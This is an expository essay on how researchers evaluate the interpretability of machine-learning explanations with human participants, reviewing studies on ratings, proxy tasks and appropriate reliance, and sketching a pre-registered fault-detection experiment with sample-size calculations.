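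Lipton also distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model has simulatability if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, and decomposability if every input and weight has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether it can be proved to reach a single solution. A linear model with thousands of features has algorithmic transparency, but nobody could calculate its output by hand in a reasonable time. The weights of linear models can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

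Simulatability in Lipton's sense is a property of the model, while Hase and Bansal's score is based on how well people predict a model's outputs. Someone might predict a random forest's outputs well without following any of its trees.

Ten years later, Billa and colleagues still describe interpretability as ill-defined. They used Lipton's three kinds of transparency to classify the models in their comparison, and limited the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. A depth limit is a reasonable guess about what people can follow, but it doesn't measure how well they follow a given tree.

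Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a latent property, which researchers can neither set nor measure directly. Researchers can change the number of features or hide the weights, then measure whether people predict the model's output better or catch more of its mistakes. What counts as interpretable then depends on users' behavior rather than the designer's intuition. In their first experiment, seeing the weights of a two-feature model helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. No single score could describe both results, so a claim that something is interpretable has to specify the model, how people see it, who they are and what they are trying to do.

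### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or show something to people in terms they understand. They argue that people need it when a problem is incompletely specified, for example when nobody can list every way a system might fail or write down everything that fairness requires. Postal sorting machines don't need to be interpretable, because their mistakes do little harm or long experience has shown that they work.

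Their definition doesn't settle how to tell whether an explanation is understandable, so they describe three levels of evidence.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | People, often from the general public, doing a simplified task | Participants use explanations to predict a model's output |
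| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the rules in a model |

Experiments with intended users give the best evidence but take the most time and money. In these experiments, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also testing explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation could help. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. Formal measures are most appropriate once experiments have shown that they reflect something useful to people. Researchers can also use them when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

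Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplified tasks and formal measures predict success in real use. To find out, they suggested building a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and users' results in the cells. Patterns in the table could suggest a method for a new task. A bedside nurse and a content moderator might need similar explanations because both have to judge a single case quickly, while a scientist may have days to study a model. But filling each cell would require a separate experiment in a real application.

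### How rarely researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers about explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers reviewed those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

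This percentage is a minimum, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. The search terms also omitted the word "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have been left out of the 253. The total probably includes many papers with no new method to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such experiments, the share would be only 7%.

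They also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. About one in five included an evaluation with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The review is probably a better guide to how often researchers test new methods, because the reviewers started with few enough papers to examine.

Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues found that in many evaluations, researchers asked people little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

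### Do formal measures predict what people find useful?

Skipping user experiments would do little harm if formal measures gave the same answers. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) tested whether they do in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, using photographs of happy and angry faces. Three attribution methods ranked the pixels by their importance to an emotion classifier. The researchers showed 62 people only the top-ranked pixels, increasing from 5% to 60% of the image, and asked them to name the emotion. They gave the same partial images to the classifier.

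People did best with pixels chosen by guided backpropagation and worst with pixels chosen by plain gradients. The difference was clearest when they could see about 15% of the image. The classifier's own accuracy did not rank the methods consistently, and at some levels of visibility it was highest with plain gradients. A developer who used only the automated test might therefore have chosen the method that helped people least.

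However, the two tests measure different things, so neither can replace the other. The human test shows which pixels are useful to people, while the automated test is closer to a test of faithfulness. For example, a method that traced the outline of a mouth would help people recognise a smile even if the classifier had used the background.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven formal measures with people's ratings. The measures included how many features a counterfactual changes and how close the altered case is to real ones. On average, about 24 people rated each of 85 counterfactuals, which came from models of mushroom edibility, obesity and heart disease. They rated qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying each explanation was.

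Across all 85, only one measure, the trust score, correlated significantly with the combined rating. It compares how close an altered case is to real cases of its new class and to those of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Some relationships reversed between data sets. For example, a measure of how unrelated the changed features are to one another correlated negatively with several ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data. Combining measures did not reliably help.

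Liedeker and colleagues report that with 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, they could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5, so they may have missed moderate relationships within a single data set. But a developer who wants to replace people with a formula needs a strong relationship, and the study was large enough to detect one if it held across all three data sets.

### Do ratings predict performance?

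A weak correlation with ratings would matter less if the ratings were poor measures. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested ratings by including "placebic" explanations, which contained no useful information. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the right answer. One group also received a useful explanation, another a placebic one, and the third no explanation. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help.

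People who received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who received placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Researchers therefore could not tell from satisfaction ratings which explanations had taught people something. The useful explanations also led to higher bonus payments than no explanation, though the difference in average error between these two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.073).

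Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, describe an earlier chess experiment. A placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful version was that the move attacked the king and rook at once. Again, only the useful explanations improved performance. In both experiments, researchers wrote the explanations, and the aim was to teach a task rather than to describe a flawed model. The results are still a good reason to include a placebo group, because comparing explanations only with no explanation can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of getting any explanation at all.

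*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) similarly reports that the explanation style that users rated most effective was not the most effective by objective measures.

### Do prediction tasks predict decisions?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify the fat content as above a certain level. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answers, and 65 saw both answers and explanations.

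For half of the meals, people given explanations saw four other meals that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

| Result | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Which they preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
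| Correct answers when the AI made an error: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People performed similarly on the prediction task with either explanation. In the decision task, they were better at overriding the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, but they trusted the ingredient lists more. A designer who relied on either the prediction scores or the trust ratings would have missed the advantage of showing similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

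They suspect that people have to study the explanations to predict an AI's answer but can skip them when making a decision. The ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have accepted the AI's answer instead of checking them. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how closely people looked at the explanations.

Explanations of either kind also raised accuracy, from 68% with the AI's answers alone to 74% (p = 0.02). This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the explanations. Only 19 people saw answers alone, and the test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

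The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, a method designers often use to test software. Eight preferred the similar meals, like most people in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so studies that use this method may overestimate how carefully people will read explanations at work.

Prediction tests are still useful. An auditor may need to know exactly how a model will respond to new cases, and accuracy at predicting those responses is then the right measure. But that accuracy does not necessarily show how well people will make decisions.

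### Do people read an explanation as intended?

An explanation can also fail because people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 people 150 sentences each. The shading of each word supposedly indicated its importance to a model, but the researchers had chosen it at random. They asked each person to rate the importance of one word per sentence, which required only reading the colour.

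The ratings also depended on factors other than the shading, such as word length and sentence length. People tended to rate short words as less important. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, so part of the problem was that long words have a larger coloured area.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes measuring whether different people interpret the same explanation in the same way, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

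κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people look at 100 explanations and decide whether glucose was the main reason for each prediction. Each answers yes 30 times, and they agree on 90. They would be expected to agree on 58 by chance, so κ is (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.76. A high κ doesn't prove that the answers are right, since people who share a bias, such as underrating short words, will agree with one another. Researchers also have to compare the answers with what the explanations show.

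### Different definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about what to count when they measure decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice. Ten used what they call the traditional view, based only on the advice and the final decision. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which also takes into account what the person would have decided alone.

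The two views can give very different results. Suppose a model gives correct advice about 80 patients, and a doctor is right about 70 of them alone and 76 with the advice. The traditional view gives a following rate of 95% (76 of 80). The appropriateness view counts only the ten patients the doctor initially got wrong. If the doctor corrected six of those and kept the 70 answers that were already right, the rate is 60%. The lower figure is better evidence of the advice's influence, because the doctor didn't need it for the other 70 patients.

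The remaining two experiments used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on people's decisions is beneficial or harmful.

To measure what people would have decided alone, researchers usually ask them to decide before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Deciding first can change how people use the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision. If a hospital's software shows the advice immediately, an experiment that asks for a decision first may overestimate how well doctors will use it. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to see the advice immediately and check whether their final decisions differ from those of the other participants.

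Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong. The 22 reviewed experiments had about 309 participants on average, but 20 recruited members of the public or other novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

### A study that could compare solutions

A study that answers the 2016 request would give everyone the same task and data and vary the help they receive. For example, participants could inspect a model that predicts diabetes and decide whether a hospital should use it. Everyone would see the same patients' records and outcomes, along with the model's scores and accuracy. The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

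| Group | Model | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Black box | None |
| Explanations | Same black box | SHAP values for each patient and charts that combine them |
| Adjustable inputs | Same black box | Controls for changing a patient's values and seeing the new score |
| Interpretable model | Explainable boosting machine | The model's own curves |

Three of the groups use the same black box, so any difference among them beyond chance must come from the help they receive. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave everyone identical predictions for the same reason. The fourth group has to use another model, so its result reflects both the model and the charts. This is acceptable because a hospital would also have to choose between the two models as packages. The researchers should report both models' accuracy on sound data so that readers can weigh any gain in finding faults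 against any loss of accuracy. A fifth group could receive placebo explanations, such as a chart that only repeats the score.

To know which answers are right, the researchers have to plant the faults themselves. They could fill in missing glucose values with the average, or add a billing code that doctors enter only after diagnosing diabetes. They would train both kinds of model on the altered records and run test cases to confirm that both had learned the fault.

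The choice of faults could decide which group does best. An additive model's curves directly show that missing glucose values were filled in with the average, but people may have to change the inputs to notice that a feature never reaches the model. The researchers should take several kinds of fault from real incidents, decide on the mix in advance and use the same mix in every group.

Each participant should also inspect a model without a planted fault. Otherwise, someone who called every model faulty would appear to be good at finding faults. Participants would succeed only if they named the affected feature and described the fault. Two raters who don't know which group a report came from would score it, and kappa would measure their agreement. The raters should check any unexpected complaint by querying the model, which may have a real fault that nobody planted.

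The main result would be the share of people in each group who find the planted fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a similar measure, debugging utility, for errors that people repair:

debugging utility = P(error fixed with explanation) − P(error fixed without explanation)

Counting the faults participants find is more practical here, because many people who could recognise a fault in a diabetes model couldn't retrain it. The researchers could also ask participants to predict the model's output for new patients and to rate the help they received. If the prediction scores and ratings ranked the groups differently from fault detection, that would be further evidence against using them as substitutes for it.

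Study participants should be the people who would do the job. If data scientists approve models at a hospital, results from nurses may not apply to them, or vice versa.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should pre-register the study by publishing their hypotheses, their rules for excluding participants and their main analysis. Otherwise, with four groups and several outcomes, they could search the results for a favourable comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their first experiment this way. They chose not to predict which group would best correct the model's mistakes, and they labelled a later analysis of information overload as unplanned.

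### How many people it needs

Suppose 20% of people find the fault with predictions alone, and the researchers would consider an explanation worthwhile if it raised this to 35%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. The number of people per group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

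where *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35 and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 3.10 and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives 138 people per group, or 552 for four groups. With 25 people per group, as in the 2018 study of house prices, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it went from 20% to about 58%.

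Other comparisons require more people:

| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 35%, one comparison | 138 |
| 20% and 35%, threshold corrected for three comparisons | 185 |
| 35% and 45%, one comparison | 376 |

The corrected threshold applies if the researchers compare each of the other three groups with the predictions-only group. The last row is closest to what Krause and colleagues asked for, because two useful methods are likely to differ from each other by less than either differs from no help. A study with 138 people per group could show that SHAP values and adjustable inputs both help without showing which is better.

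### Experts' time and learning over weeks

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid the 1,250 people in their first experiment $2.50 each, or $3,125 in total. Paying 552 doctors $150 each for an hour on the diabetes study would cost $82,800, and recruiting that many might be harder than paying them. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow the field down. They want cheaper tests that correctly predict the results of realistic ones.

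Researchers can save money by testing the materials on members of the public and using experts only for the main comparison. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest giving experts a shorter or partial version of their task. Replacing human participants with language models would be cheaper still, but Hong and Roth's results suggest that the models can benefit from explanations far more than people do.

Each expert could also inspect several faulty models, which would reduce the number of experts needed. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so four inspections by one doctor provide less information than single inspections by four doctors. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.2, having each person do four inspections raises the required number of inspections by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. Each group would then need about 221 inspections, which 56 people could provide,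 so four groups would need 224 experts instead of 552. The faults would have to differ and appear in random order, since someone who has just found a leaked billing code will probably look for another.

Spreading the inspections over four weeks would also show whether people improve with practice. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Researchers who run only a single session may underrate a complicated tool that takes time to learn, or overrate one that people stop using once the novelty wears off. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit 70 people per group to keep 56.

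With 56 people per group, the study could estimate the average benefit over the four weeks, but not track it from week to week. In any one week, it would have only about a 43% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%. To test each week separately with 80% power, the study would again need 138 people per group, and all of them would have to return every week.
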